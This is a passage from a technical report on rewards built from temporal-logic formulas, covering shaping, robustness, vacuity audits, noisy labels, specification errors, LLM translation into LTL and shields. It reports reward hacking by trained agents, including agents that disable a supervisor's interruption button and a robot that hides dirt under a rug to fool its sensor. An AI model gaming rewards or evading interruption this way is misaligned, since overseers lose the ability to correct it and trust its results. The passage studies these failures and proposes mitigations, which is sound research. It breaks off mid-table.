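If the potential is zero in every state where a run can end, shaping adds only −Φ(s₀) to the run's total reward. The agent cannot affect its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected total by the same amount and does not change how the policies rank.

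In the corridor, let the potential be 0.5 while the robot has the key and 0 otherwise. The robot gets a reward of 0.45 for picking up the key, −0.05 for stepping back to the middle, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for opening the door. The discounted total is 0.45 − 0.045 + 0.405 = 0.81, the same as before, but the robot now gets its first reward after one step instead of three.

The potential must depend only on the state, which here is the product state, since the cell alone does not show whether the robot has the key. If an episode stops at a time limit, the potential must be zero at that point, and the time must be part of the state. Otherwise, the leftover term rewards the robot for where it is at the end.

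Paying robustness at every step has no such protection. Suppose the robot in the running example receives the smaller of its safety margin and its goal margin after each step. Its first run in this report, which kept 0.7 m clear and reached the goal at step 4, collects −5.3 in total. Here is a run that takes a shortcut past a person:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance (m) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
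| Distance to goal (m) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reward for the step | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

It collects −2.8, so training favours it, although it violates the formula at step 1. The robustness of the whole trajectory ranks the two runs correctly, at 0.1 and −0.1. The same margins could safely be used as a potential, because the shaping terms would cancel. But potential-based shaping cannot repair a faulty reward. Adding it to one of the Rabin rewards would preserve the policy that fails a third of the time.

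### Guarantees against feedback

| Reward | What its best policy achieves | Formulas it accepts | When it gives feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness at the end | Highest average robustness | Any that the finished episode can decide | Once per run |
| Recent history in the state | No reliable bound when outcomes are random | One outer operator around a short inner formula | Every step, once the window is full |
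| Automaton with a final payment | Highest satisfaction probability, without discounting | LTL on finite trajectories | Once per run |
| Limit-deterministic Büchi automaton | Highest satisfaction probability, for ζ close enough to 1 | All of LTL | At most once per run |
| STL reward machine of Bozkurt and colleagues | Certain satisfaction, if the total reward is exactly 1 | All of STL, within the memory limit | Every step |
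| Potential-based shaping | The same as the reward it supplements | The same as the reward it supplements | Every step |

The rewards that maximise satisfaction probability are given at most once per run, and potential-based shaping can add feedback without changing which policies are optimal. For the running example, a designer could give a reward of 1 if the three-state automaton finishes in "reached", include the automaton's state and the step number in the robot's state, and use the distance to the goal as a potential that drops to zero at the end. This reward ignores margins, so a robot that passes a person at 0.51 m does as well as one that passes at 2 m. If the margin matters, the designer can raise the clearance threshold in the formula. These guarantees concern the best possible policy, and a neural network trained for a limited time may fall well short of it.

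## How policies exploit rewards built from formulas

In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designer did not want. Li and colleagues proposed robustness as a training reward in 2016, partly to prevent this. Their example, taken from earlier work on AI safety, was an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded each time it picks up rubbish, and so may learn to make a mess and clean it up. They blamed reward hacking on ad-hoc rewards, which capture complicated tasks badly, and argued for deriving the reward from a formula with an exact meaning. They noted that a run satisfies the formula whenever its robustness is above zero.

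A formula does prevent that trick. The robot's original reward adds up over time, so the robot earns more each time it makes a mess and cleans it up. The robustness of "eventually the office is clean" is a maximum over time, so a robot that has cleaned the office once gains nothing by dirtying it and cleaning it again.

The wider hope was that a policy with a high formal reward would behave as the formula requires. That depends on three premises:

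1. A policy that earns more reward satisfies the formula more often.
2. A run that satisfies the formula has put each of its clauses to the test.
3. The propositions and distances behind the reward match the world.

The argument also assumes that the formula says what its author meant, which can fail even if all three premises hold.

### A higher average with more failures

The guarantee about the sign of robustness applies to a single run, but training maximises the average robustness over many runs. The policy with the highest average can therefore fail often, as in the earlier choice between a small and a large target. For example, a cautious policy might score 0.1 in every run, while a risky one scores 1.0 in 70% of its runs and −0.5 in the rest. Training favours the risky policy because it averages 0.55, even though it violates the formula in 30% of its runs.

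Jones and colleagues had stated the two possible aims as separate problems in 2015. For a policy π that produces trajectories τ, they are

$$\max_\pi \Pr[\tau \models \varphi] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[\rho(\varphi,\tau)]$$

A learner can maximise either the probability of satisfying the formula or the average robustness. Average robustness gives credit for near misses, and it is also useful when no policy can satisfy the formula. In that case every policy has a satisfaction probability of zero, so a learner that maximises this probability may return any policy. Average robustness still favours the policy that comes closest to satisfying the formula.

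Their experiments support this preference. Only the policy trained on robustness succeeded on the repeated-visit task described earlier. In a simpler task, a robot had to reach a coloured region within a deadline. After 300 training episodes, both policies satisfied the formula in all 500 test runs. Average robustness was 0.26 for the policy trained on robustness and 0.23 for the other. Jones and colleagues explain that a robot deep inside a region has a large margin and is also unlikely to leave by accident, so the two aims favour much the same behaviour on this task. The risky policy above is a calculated example, and neither task produced a policy like it.

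One remedy is to give a reward only when a run satisfies the formula, as the automaton with a final reward does. The cautious policy then averages 1 and the risky one 0.7, but runs that nearly satisfy the formula get nothing.

One compromise is to cap the margin at some value c, replacing ρ with the smaller of ρ and c. With c = 0.1, the cautious policy still averages 0.1, but the risky one falls to 0.07 − 0.15 = −0.08. No run can earn more than c, so a policy that keeps a margin of at least c in every run earns the highest possible average, and any policy that sometimes violates the formula earns less.

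The designer has to choose a c that some policy can reliably reach. With c = 0.5, the risky policy averages 0.2 and ranks first again. If no policy can reach c every time, the size of the failures also distorts the ranking. With c = 0.1, a policy that succeeds in 90% of runs and otherwise fails by 2 averages −0.11, while one that succeeds in only 60% and otherwise fails by 0.01 averages 0.056. Limiting losses to −0.1 as well restores the right order, because the first policy then averages 0.08 and the second still averages 0.056, but a failure by 0.2 then gets the same reward as a failure by 2.

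### Satisfying a clause by never triggering it

A rule about requests can hold simply because no requests arrive, which is called vacuous satisfaction. Hardware verification engineers encountered this problem long before anyone trained a policy on a formula. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) cites researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

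A hardware design is fixed before verification starts, so a vacuous pass is an accident. Reinforcement learning searches through possible behaviours, including those that avoid a clause's trigger. If doing what the clause requires takes extra time or effort, avoiding the trigger may be the easiest way to get the full reward.

Lorenzo Bacchiani's *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, published in September 2026, measures how often trained policies do this. Its main example is FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani added an activation square and a reset square, and used the formula

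$$F\,\text{goal} \;\wedge\; G\,\neg\text{hole} \;\wedge\; G(\text{act} \rightarrow F\,\text{reset})$$

The last clause means that if the agent ever steps on the activation square, it must visit the reset square then or later. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses the activation square and later the reset square, while the other avoids the activation square. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward.

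To find out whether the reset requirement mattered in a given run, the audit replaces "reset" with "false", as if resetting were impossible. "If act, then eventually false" can hold only if the agent never activates, so the formula becomes stricter:

$$F\,\text{goal} \;\wedge\; G\,\neg\text{hole} \;\wedge\; G\,\neg\text{act}$$

A run along the second route still satisfies this version, but a run along the first route fails because its success depended on the reset. Deleting the clause would not distinguish the two, because every run that satisfies the full formula also satisfies the shorter one. A policy's vacuity is the share of its runs satisfying the original formula that also satisfy the stricter one.

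Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards. The task-only reward did not depend on the formula, the sparse reward depended only on whether the finished run satisfied it, and the shaped reward added a potential based on the distance to acceptance. The table compares each policy's vacuity with the average for other trained policies that had nearly the same satisfaction probability and task reward.

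| Reward | Average excess vacuity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 |
| Task-only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

The excess was positive for 44 of the 50 policies trained on the sparse reward. The three averages nearly cancel out because the comparison group consists of the trained policies themselves, so the informative figure is the difference of about 0.4 between the sparse and shaped rewards. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so both routes are optimal under either reward, and the difference comes from which route the learner tends to learn. A guarantee about the optimal policies therefore doesn't determine whether the trained agent will ever use the clause.

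The result held when Bacchiani made the rewards ten times larger or smaller, used a different learning algorithm, and varied the learning settings. But this was the only task where the audit found that the choice of reward changed vacuity among equally successful policies.

In Taxi, the agent had 22 steps to pick up a passenger and drop them off, and if it entered a maintenance-warning state, it had to visit a particular location afterwards. All the policies, five for each reward, avoided the warning, so their perfect scores are no evidence that the taxi would go for maintenance when warned. The policies trained without the formula also avoided the warning, so the formal reward doesn't explain the behaviour. In a third task, the agent could collect coffee and mail in either order. About half the policies never used one order and about half never used the other, but the choice of reward didn't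 explain which order a policy left unused.

Whether avoiding a rule's trigger is a failure depends on the trigger. If a robot must mop up any water it spills, it does better by never spilling any. But moving a patient's call button out of reach is a serious failure for a robot that must come when the button is pressed. Both rules have the same logical form, and in both cases the audit shows only that a clause went unused.

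A designer can rule out avoidance by adding a clause that requires the trigger to occur. Agents can learn to meet this requirement, at least on a small grid. Bacchiani trained 50 agents to visit the activation square and 50 to avoid it, and all 100 learned their task. In the spilled-water example, however, the added clause would reward the robot for spilling water. It is safer for the designer to have water spilled in front of the robot during training or testing. Bacchiani recommends tests that force the trigger and, when two policies perform equally well, choosing the one that exercises the conditional clause.

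The same weakness appears in program verification. *SpecRL* (2026) describes training a model to write formal specifications for programs, with a reward that depends on whether a verifier can prove them. A trivial postcondition such as "ensures true" always passes, so it can score higher than a meaningful specification that the verifier rejects. So can a specification with the precondition "requires false", because its postconditions apply only in circumstances that can't occur. This is the same flaw as in a rule about a request that never arrives. *SpecRL* gives such specifications a reward of zero as a precaution, so that the policy doesn't learn to prefer them. A phrase like "ensures true" is easy to detect, but a trajectory that avoids a clause's trigger looks like any other successful trajectory until someone tests the clause.

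### When the formula does prevent an exploit

Bacchiani's experiments also provide good evidence for the hope expressed in 2016. One environment, Safe Interruptibility, comes from DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small worlds built to expose faulty objectives. The agent has to reach a goal, and a supervisor can interrupt it on the way. The agent can press a button to disable the interruption, which makes the task reward easier to earn.

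Of the 50 agents trained only on the task reward, 47 exploited it by pressing the button. With either reward based on the formula "eventually reach the goal and never press the button", none of the 50 agents pressed it. These agents satisfied the formula in half of their runs, the most possible in this environment.

It worked because whoever wrote the formula knew about the button. Without that clause, the formula would have been "eventually reach the goal", which would have given an agent the same incentive to press the button as the task reward did.

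A correct formula also does not ensure that training succeeds. In Absent Supervisor, another of the DeepMind worlds, all 50 agents trained on the sparse reward satisfied the formula only half the time, while all 50 trained on the shaped reward satisfied it every time. On two larger grids taken from research on shielding, training with the sparse reward failed in all 39 runs, even with up to two million episodes, while training with the shaped reward succeeded in all 39.

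### When the labels are wrong

If a labelling function marks a red light as green, the reward is calculated as if the light were green. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), by a Toronto group separate from the Boston group that wrote the 2016 paper, describes two ways an agent could exploit this.

In the first, a car must drive through a junction to collect a package and then drive home, without ever crossing on red. It can only see ahead, so it can't see the light while reversing through the junction. At each step, a program estimates the chance that the light is red and rounds this estimate to true or false. The simulated light is red about 36% of the time, so when the car reverses without having seen it, the best possible estimate is 0.36, which rounds to "not red".

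When a car crosses in reverse, the classifier correctly estimates a 0.36 probability that the light is red, but this is rounded to zero, so the car's records never show it crossing on red. If the car reverses both ways, with enough time between the crossings to make them independent, the true chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.64², or 59%. A reward calculated from those records favours reversing over waiting for a green light. A better classifier would not help, because the error comes from the rounding.

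The second example keeps the probabilities instead of rounding them. A household robot has to make sure that the dishes are clean, the table is clear and the rubbish bin is empty. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can't tell until it enters the kitchen. Suppose the program treats each step's estimate as independent of the last. After t steps outside the kitchen, its belief that the dishes were clean at some point is

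$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{t}$$

This gives 33% after one step, 87% after five and 98% after ten. The true probability stays at one in three, because dirty dishes stay dirty while the robot waits. The chance that all three chores are done is 1 in 27, or about 4%, but the program's estimate reaches about 95% after ten steps. A robot acting on that estimate has little reason to enter the kitchen before returning to its charger.

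Both examples were derived on paper. Li and colleagues then trained policies on the two tasks, but they based the reward on the true labels and used estimates only for the agent's memory. A car that ran a red light was therefore still penalised when it got home, whatever its memory recorded. As the analysis predicted, rounding failed completely on the junction task and independent updating failed completely on the kitchen task, though each made progress on the other task. These results show that bad labels can prevent learning, but they do not show a car learning to reverse.

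In a simpler experiment, trained agents did rely on a labelling error. A robot on a grid had to dig up gold and take it to a depot, using fixed estimates of how likely each square was to contain gold. Digging twice in the same square is pointless, because either every dig there yields gold or none does. With independent updating, though, each dig raised the robot's belief that it had found gold, and the trained policies usually dug repeatedly in one square. A version that accounted for the link between digs in the same square performed much better when the estimates were wrong.

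### Keeping track of uncertain labels

Li and colleagues propose training a recurrent network to predict the state of the reward machine from the whole history, instead of estimating each label separately. The policy then acts on that prediction. In the kitchen, the network can learn that waiting outside changes nothing. On both tasks, this worked about as well as giving the agent the true state, while a recurrent policy that had to learn the task's structure without being given it did poorly. Training the network requires correct reward-machine states, which a simulator can supply but a robot on the ward can't.

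Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed their idea further two years later in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. They find that when the agent can't observe everything, rounding and independent updating can both give wrong beliefs however good the label estimates are, while predicting the machine's state directly avoids the problem. They also prove that the choice of label estimator doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, assuming the reward during training is correct. The estimator then affects only how easily an agent finds that behaviour.

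Labelling errors can have lasting effects even on a policy that learned from perfect labels. Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten agents on each of two small worlds until they always succeeded, then corrupted a share of their labels at random. In CookieWorld, where the agent presses a button and looks for the cookie that appears, success fell to 84% with 10% of labels corrupted and to 61% with 30%. In SymbolWorld, where a sign tells the agent which symbol to collect, success was still 97% with 30% corrupted, but in every failure the agent had gone to the wrong symbol. The reward machine's state records which task the agent was given, so if the label is corrupted just as the agent reads the sign, the machine moves to the state for a different task and stays there, even if every later label is correct.

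*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayes' rule to decide how far to trust each detection. Suppose an event occurs in 1% of steps, and the sensor detects 95% of real events but also gives a false alarm in 5% of steps without one. When the sensor reports an event, the probability that it really happened is only 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 16%. The system learns the reward machine from records of these uncertain detections, and learns a new one whenever a run doesn't seem to fit the current machine.

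In October, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) published an extended version, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, which also handles continuous environments and neural-network policies. Across a range of noise levels, its agents did about as well as those with handwritten reward machines and better than those that relied on a recurrent network for memory.

These results are useful for random sensor noise, but they don't show that a policy won't exploit a faulty label. The 2024 version assumes that the agent always knows when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, so a sensor error can't earn it the final reward. It also derives the probability of each event from that step's sensor reading alone. A camera with mud on its lens makes the same mistake at every step, and an agent that treats those readings as independent evidence has the same problem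 as the robot outside the kitchen.

### When the labels also set the reward

Outside a simulator, there may be no true reward to train on. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on a fixed set of labelled trajectories, then uses its labels to calculate the agent's rewards and memory. No one has to write a labelling function by hand, and the resulting agents outperformed the alternatives when judged by the true labels. But any mistake the classifier makes becomes part of the objective. Training can also lead the agent into states unlike those in the original data, where the classifier is least reliable.

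*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) describes a small experiment with a cleaning robot on a grid with four pieces of dirt. Osei trained the robot using a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor counted the cell as clean either way. After 500 training episodes, the robot covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. It still scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor's count. The reward was a count rather than a temporal formula, but a formula that took its proposition "clean" from this sensor would have had the same flaw.

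Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for still carrying some at the end. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, and the sensor again showed 23. In this world, the penalty exactly equals the gap between the sensor's gain and the dirt actually delivered, so a strict limit on the penalised behaviour would also limit the gap. The second robot also had 300 more training episodes and 20 demonstrations of genuine cleaning, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the change. To impose the penalty, the designer had to know about the rug and be able to detect its use, which would have been enough to correct the label "clean" instead.

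Cautious labelling is sometimes enough. For a hazard such as a red light, the program can record a violation unless the probability that there was no red light is at least, say, 95%. It would then always record a car that reverses without seeing the light as crossing on red. For an achievement such as clean dishes, the program can withhold credit until the probability that they are clean is equally high. However, a robot with poor sensors may then get no reward for work it has done. Cautious labelling also doesn't help with the rug, because that sensor gives wrong readings with high confidence.

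### What a readable formula lets a reviewer check

A defender of formal rewards can reply that a formula at least makes these gaps open to inspection, and the comparison with handmade rewards supports this. For the toast-placing robot, the alternative that Li and colleagues tried was a weighted sum of the distance to the slot, the distance to the toaster and the gripper's position. A reviewer could not tell from the three weights how many near-collisions the robot would accept to reach the slot sooner. With a formula, the reviewer can count the runs that satisfy it, whatever their average score, and so expose the risky policy. The reviewer can also replace one part of a clause with "false" and re-evaluate the recorded runs without retraining anything.

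It is much harder to find out whether a clause influenced training. Comparing an agent trained with the clause to one trained without it may not answer the question. On FrozenLake, both routes satisfy the formula with or without the reset clause, so both earn the full reward. If the two agents behave differently, they may have just settled on different, equally good routes. Bacchiani proves that this problem arises whenever some policy satisfies the stronger formula with certainty. In 173 published task specifications, the audit examined 4,526 places where someone could weaken a formula for such an experiment, and only 631 passed even the basic checks for a meaningful change.

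All of Bacchiani's worlds are small enough for a program to tabulate every state and compute the best policy exactly. For a large neural-network policy, a reviewer could still estimate satisfaction and vacuity from sampled runs. But determining whether the policy could have satisfied the formula without avoiding the trigger would require a further search, and the result would be approximate.

A readable formula helps least when the labels are wrong, because checks on recorded runs use the same labels as the reward. If a robot hides dirt from its sensor, the recorded runs label the dirty cells as clean, and every formula about clean cells is evaluated using those wrong labels. To catch this, a reviewer needs a measurement that the reward didn't use, such as the amount of dirt in the bin.

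## Whether the formula says what its author meant

A robot can do the wrong thing even when its monitor evaluates a formula exactly and its policy satisfies that formula in every run, because the formula's author may have written the wrong one. Monitors and training algorithms receive only the formula, so they cannot compare it with what the author intended. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than from errors in implementing them.

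### Small differences between formulas

Each row below pairs two formulas that an author could easily confuse. The operator W, "weak until", works like U except that its second part never has to become true.

| Formula | Similar formula | A run that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| GF dock (always eventually) | FG dock (eventually always) | A robot that returns to its dock every hour, forever, satisfies only GF |
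| F₍₀,₁₀₎ charger | G₍₀,₅₀₎ F₍₀,₁₀₎ charger | A robot that reaches the charger at second 8, leaves at second 20 and never returns satisfies only the formula without G |
| closed U shelved | closed W shelved | A robot that grips the cup forever and never shelves it satisfies only W |

The mistake in the middle row can come from a misplaced bracket. Suppose the author wants the robot to reach the charger within ten seconds and always keep clear of people, but puts both requirements inside one "always". The ten-second window then restarts at every moment, so a robot that leaves the charger has to return within ten seconds. A robot that reaches the charger in time, stays there and keeps clear of people satisfies both versions, so testing only with such runs would not reveal the mistake.

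### How well people read and write formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a speaker at a robotics talk made a mistake while introducing LTL and the audience did not notice. They first had 90 students write and answer questions about LTL, then gave the most revealing questions to three more groups. The researchers in the table had all encountered LTL before.

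| Group | People | Wrong when translating LTL into English | Wrong when translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students thinking aloud, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |

When writing formulas, people's most common mistake was to leave out an "always", so that a rule meant for every step applied only to the first. When reading them, half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 confused "until" with its weak version. Another common mistake was to write "(G red) U (not red)" for a light. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but it holds whenever the light is off at the first step.

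Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well people could judge whether a formula guaranteed a goal. The study had 62 participants, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 STL specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each one, they had to decide whether every plan it allowed would win, some allowed plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

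On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants were mostly right about valid specifications and mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous error. Showing the specification as English text or a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the text. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right.

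Hurley and colleagues tried to improve on this with a similar game and a simpler choice between valid and invalid. Two of their three groups had to draw example trajectories before answering, and one of those groups also had a program check that the trajectories met the specification. The researchers excluded four of the 55 people who completed the experiment because they had been asked to think aloud, and another eight because they had given up on the task. The rest averaged 65% correct. The two drawing groups scored 66% and 67%, against 62% for the group that drew nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. The drawing groups also took about twice as long. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly tended to have drawn trajectories that satisfied it. This suggests that they found some winning runs and stopped looking for a losing one.

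These results are strong evidence against the claim that formulas are interpretable just because each symbol has an exact meaning. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and none had tested them on people. However, their own participants were mostly novices in an artificial game, and neither experiment compared formulas with alternatives such as a hand-written reward function, which might be even harder to check. The task also required people to consider every run that a formula allows. A program can search those runs much better than people can, but someone must first write down what counts as winning.

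### Translation by language models

Many researchers now use a language model to translate the user's English into a formula. Earlier translators parsed restricted English with grammar rules or matched sentences to known patterns, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026).

The usual score is the share of translations that match a reference formula. Comparing the text would mark "not eventually not clear" as wrong when the reference is "always clear", so a better test checks whether both formulas hold on exactly the same trajectories. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) used this test on 5,900 sentences. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 69% right and GPT-5.5 got 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. On instructions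 for a robot moving between coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 48%. Newer models may do better, but translation was clearly the least reliable step in this system. The software built a controller for 97% of the correctly translated instructions it could handle, and every controller satisfied its formula.

Requirements from real projects often leave the timing implicit. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, a much older model, correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one error, the formula required an output to be set at the moment the system entered a mode, although the requirement implied a delay. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes current accuracy as already useful in practice, but it also gives an example of a wrong formula that looked like a correct "if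 this, then that" rule. A quick review would miss this kind of error.

A translation can match the reference formula without matching anyone's intention. Bayat and colleagues generated their formulas at random, turned them into English by fixed rules and had language models paraphrase the English, so nobody had wanted any of the behaviours described. When no model recovered the reference formula, people inspected the paraphrase. They rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. Many of the apparent translation errors therefore came from faulty paraphrases.

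A sentence can also have two reasonable meanings when the benchmark accepts only one. Of the wrong answers Greenman and colleagues collected from the 2021 students, 18 were correct under another reading. For example, "Blue will turn on" could mean that the blue light is on now or later, or that it must change from off to on. *LTLGuard* (2026) found a benchmark sentence so garbled that its meaning was unclear even from its reference formula.

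Some researchers ask a second language model to judge whether a translation preserves the sentence's meaning. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) does this because a good translation may use different names for the same propositions, which an equivalence checker cannot match. Such a judge can accept a sensible variant, but it may misread the sentence the same way the translator did.

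### Specifications that pass and exclude almost nothing

A specification can be true of a program and still be nearly useless, as in the earlier example of "ensures true". The verifier that *SpecRL* uses for training can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is strong enough to be useful.

*SpecRL* gives a specification a reward of 0.05 if the program can extract it from the model's output, another 0.15 if it compiles, another 0.30 if the verifier proves it, and up to another 0.50 for ruling out wrong outputs. Without a special rule, the trivial specification "ensures true" would earn 0.50 from the first three parts, while a meaningful specification that the verifier could not prove would earn only 0.20. A model trained on these rewards could therefore drift towards trivial specifications, so *SpecRL* gives them zero. It reports no training run without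 this rule, so the likely size of the drift is unknown.

*SpecRL* measures how much a specification rules out by running the program, replacing its outputs with wrong ones, and checking what share of them the specification rejects. If a program returns the largest number in a list, for example, the wrong outputs for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 include 3 and 100. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list rejects 3 but accepts 100. In a test with a small model, training without this measure in the reward reduced the share of wrong outputs rejected from 22% to 19%. Training without the reward for verification raised it to 29%, but the verifier could then prove fewer specifications than before the reinforcement learning began.

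Reference specifications can be weak too. One program in the study searches a list for a name, and its reference requires only that the name is in the list if the program reports finding it. A program that always reported "not found" would satisfy that. The reference rejected two of eight wrong outputs, while the specification from *SpecRL* rejected all eight. A competing reward gave full marks to any provable specification at least as strong as the reference, so it provided no incentive to improve on one that rejected five.

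Even a specification that rejects every wrong output can fail to capture what was intended, because the tests treat whatever the program does as correct. If the program has a bug, the best-scoring specification describes the buggy behaviour.

### Learning the formula from examples

In specification mining, a program searches for a formula that fits recorded runs, such as demonstrations by a skilled operator, so nobody has to write the formula by hand. In the method Wang and colleagues use, someone labels each run as acceptable or not, and training adjusts the formula until robustness is positive on the acceptable runs and negative on the others. The training loss is also lower when the margins are larger.

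Many formulas can fit the same runs. Take the two successful runs of the robot and the shortcut in which it passed a person at 0.4 m:

| Candidate formula | First good run | Second good run | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep at least 0.5 m from people | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Stay at least 0.5 m from the goal during steps 0 to 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

Both formulas classify all three runs correctly, because the robot that took the shortcut also arrived early. The rule against arriving early has the larger margins, so its training loss is lower. A robot trained on that rule would learn to delay its arrival and nothing about people. If every recorded run is acceptable, the ambiguity is worse, since the formula "true" fits them all.

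More runs help only if the candidate formulas classify them differently. One example is a run that arrives early while keeping well clear of everyone. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that finds such runs. It lists the formulas up to a certain size that fit the labels so far, compares its current choice with a rival, and asks a teacher to label a run that satisfies only one of the two. In one example, a robot picks up two objects and then makes one delivery. The teacher rejects this run, which rules out a formula that only requires a later delivery after each pickup and leaves the intended rule, which also forbids a second pickup before the delivery.

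The method found all 36 target formulas when it compared every rival formula. It started with ten labelled trajectories and needed 6.2 more on average, or 2.5 when the trajectories had to be possible in a simulated environment. But the teacher was a program that had the target formula and never made a mistake, and the search was given the target's size to within one symbol. The method could also ask the teacher for hints, but when wrong hints of the most detailed kind narrowed the search, it found the target in only 58 of 100 runs.

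A version that used fewer labels from the teacher compared only three rival formulas at a time and stopped when none of the three led to a question. In the simulated environments, it ended with the wrong formula 135 times, and checking each result on up to 60 random runs exposed only three of these errors. Each of the other 132 wrong formulas disagreed with the target on an estimated 0.2% of random runs at most. That may be good enough for sorting recordings, but a policy trained on such a formula does not behave randomly and could learn to exploit the cases where the formula is wrong.

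### Checks before using a formula

The easiest checks to run test whether any trajectory can satisfy the formula and whether any can violate it. They catch contradictions and formulas that are always true, but little else. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translation system whose output was well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial 86.2% of the time, but equivalent to the reference only 27.8% of the time. At least 58% of its formulas therefore passed all three checks but were not equivalent to the reference. A vacuity check can add some protection by showing which clauses a set of runs never exercised. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a model checker given a wrong formula can report no violations in an unsafe plan.

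Bayat and colleagues' system translates each formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it before building a controller. This gives the user a chance to notice a missing "always". In an experiment by Siu and colleagues, however, people judged specifications no more accurately in English than in symbols, which is a reason not to rely on this check alone.

Examples may work better if a program chooses them. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating varied trajectories that only just satisfy the formula. In the running example, one of these would pass a person at 0.5 m and stop 0.5 m from the goal. An author who finds that unacceptable knows which threshold to change. One of their participants did something similar by imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to lose. An author can also collect clearly unacceptable runs and check that the formula rejects every one.

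A program could generate further examples from the common mistakes that Greenman and colleagues catalogued. It could drop an "always" or weaken an "until", then use Roy and Huang's search to find a run on which the original and altered formulas give different results. The formula's author would only have to say whether that run is acceptable. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend letting people choose between several specifications instead of approving one, to counter the tendency to answer "valid". None of these studies has tested whether such tools improve people's judgement.

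Authors should also state which clauses matter most when the robot can't satisfy them all. If someone is blocking a corridor, the robot may have to choose between keeping its distance and arriving on time. Ordinary robustness, as in the earlier example, can rank a robot that stops short of its goal below one that passes too close to a person. If the author ranks safety first, a program can compare runs on the safety clause and consider the goal only when both runs are safe or both are unsafe. The robot that stops short then ranks higher. A fixed ranking can also be wrong, for example when the robot is carrying an inhaler to someone who can't breathe.

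## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A shield is a program that sits between a policy and the machine it controls. Before an action takes effect, the shield blocks or replaces it if it could make a violation of the formula unavoidable. Suppose a car is approaching a wall too fast. A runtime monitor would only report this. Adding a penalty for crashing to the training reward would require the policy to crash in order to learn from it, and the policy might still learn to risk a rare crash to arrive sooner. Retraining would change the policy's weights, with no guarantee about situations the training did not cover. A shield does not change the weights, and it works with any policy because it checks the proposed action rather than the network that proposed it. But it needs a model of where each action can lead.

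### Working backwards from a crash

The car is d metres from the wall and moving at speed v, where d and v are whole numbers and v is at most 3. At each step, the policy raises v by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it unchanged, and the car then moves v metres. It crashes if d falls below zero.

At d = 2 and v = 2, holding the speed leads to d = 0 and v = 2. The car has not crashed yet, but even if it brakes at the next step, it will move another metre and hit the wall. A program that checked only the next state would allow the car to hold its speed and detect the problem too late.

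To find such states in advance, a program starts with the set W₀ of all states that do not violate the formula. It then repeatedly deletes every state from which no action is certain to stay inside the set:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\,s \in W_k : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ only to states in } W_k\,\}$$

The program stops when a round deletes nothing, which must happen eventually if the number of states is finite. For the car, two rounds delete something:

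| Distance to wall | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
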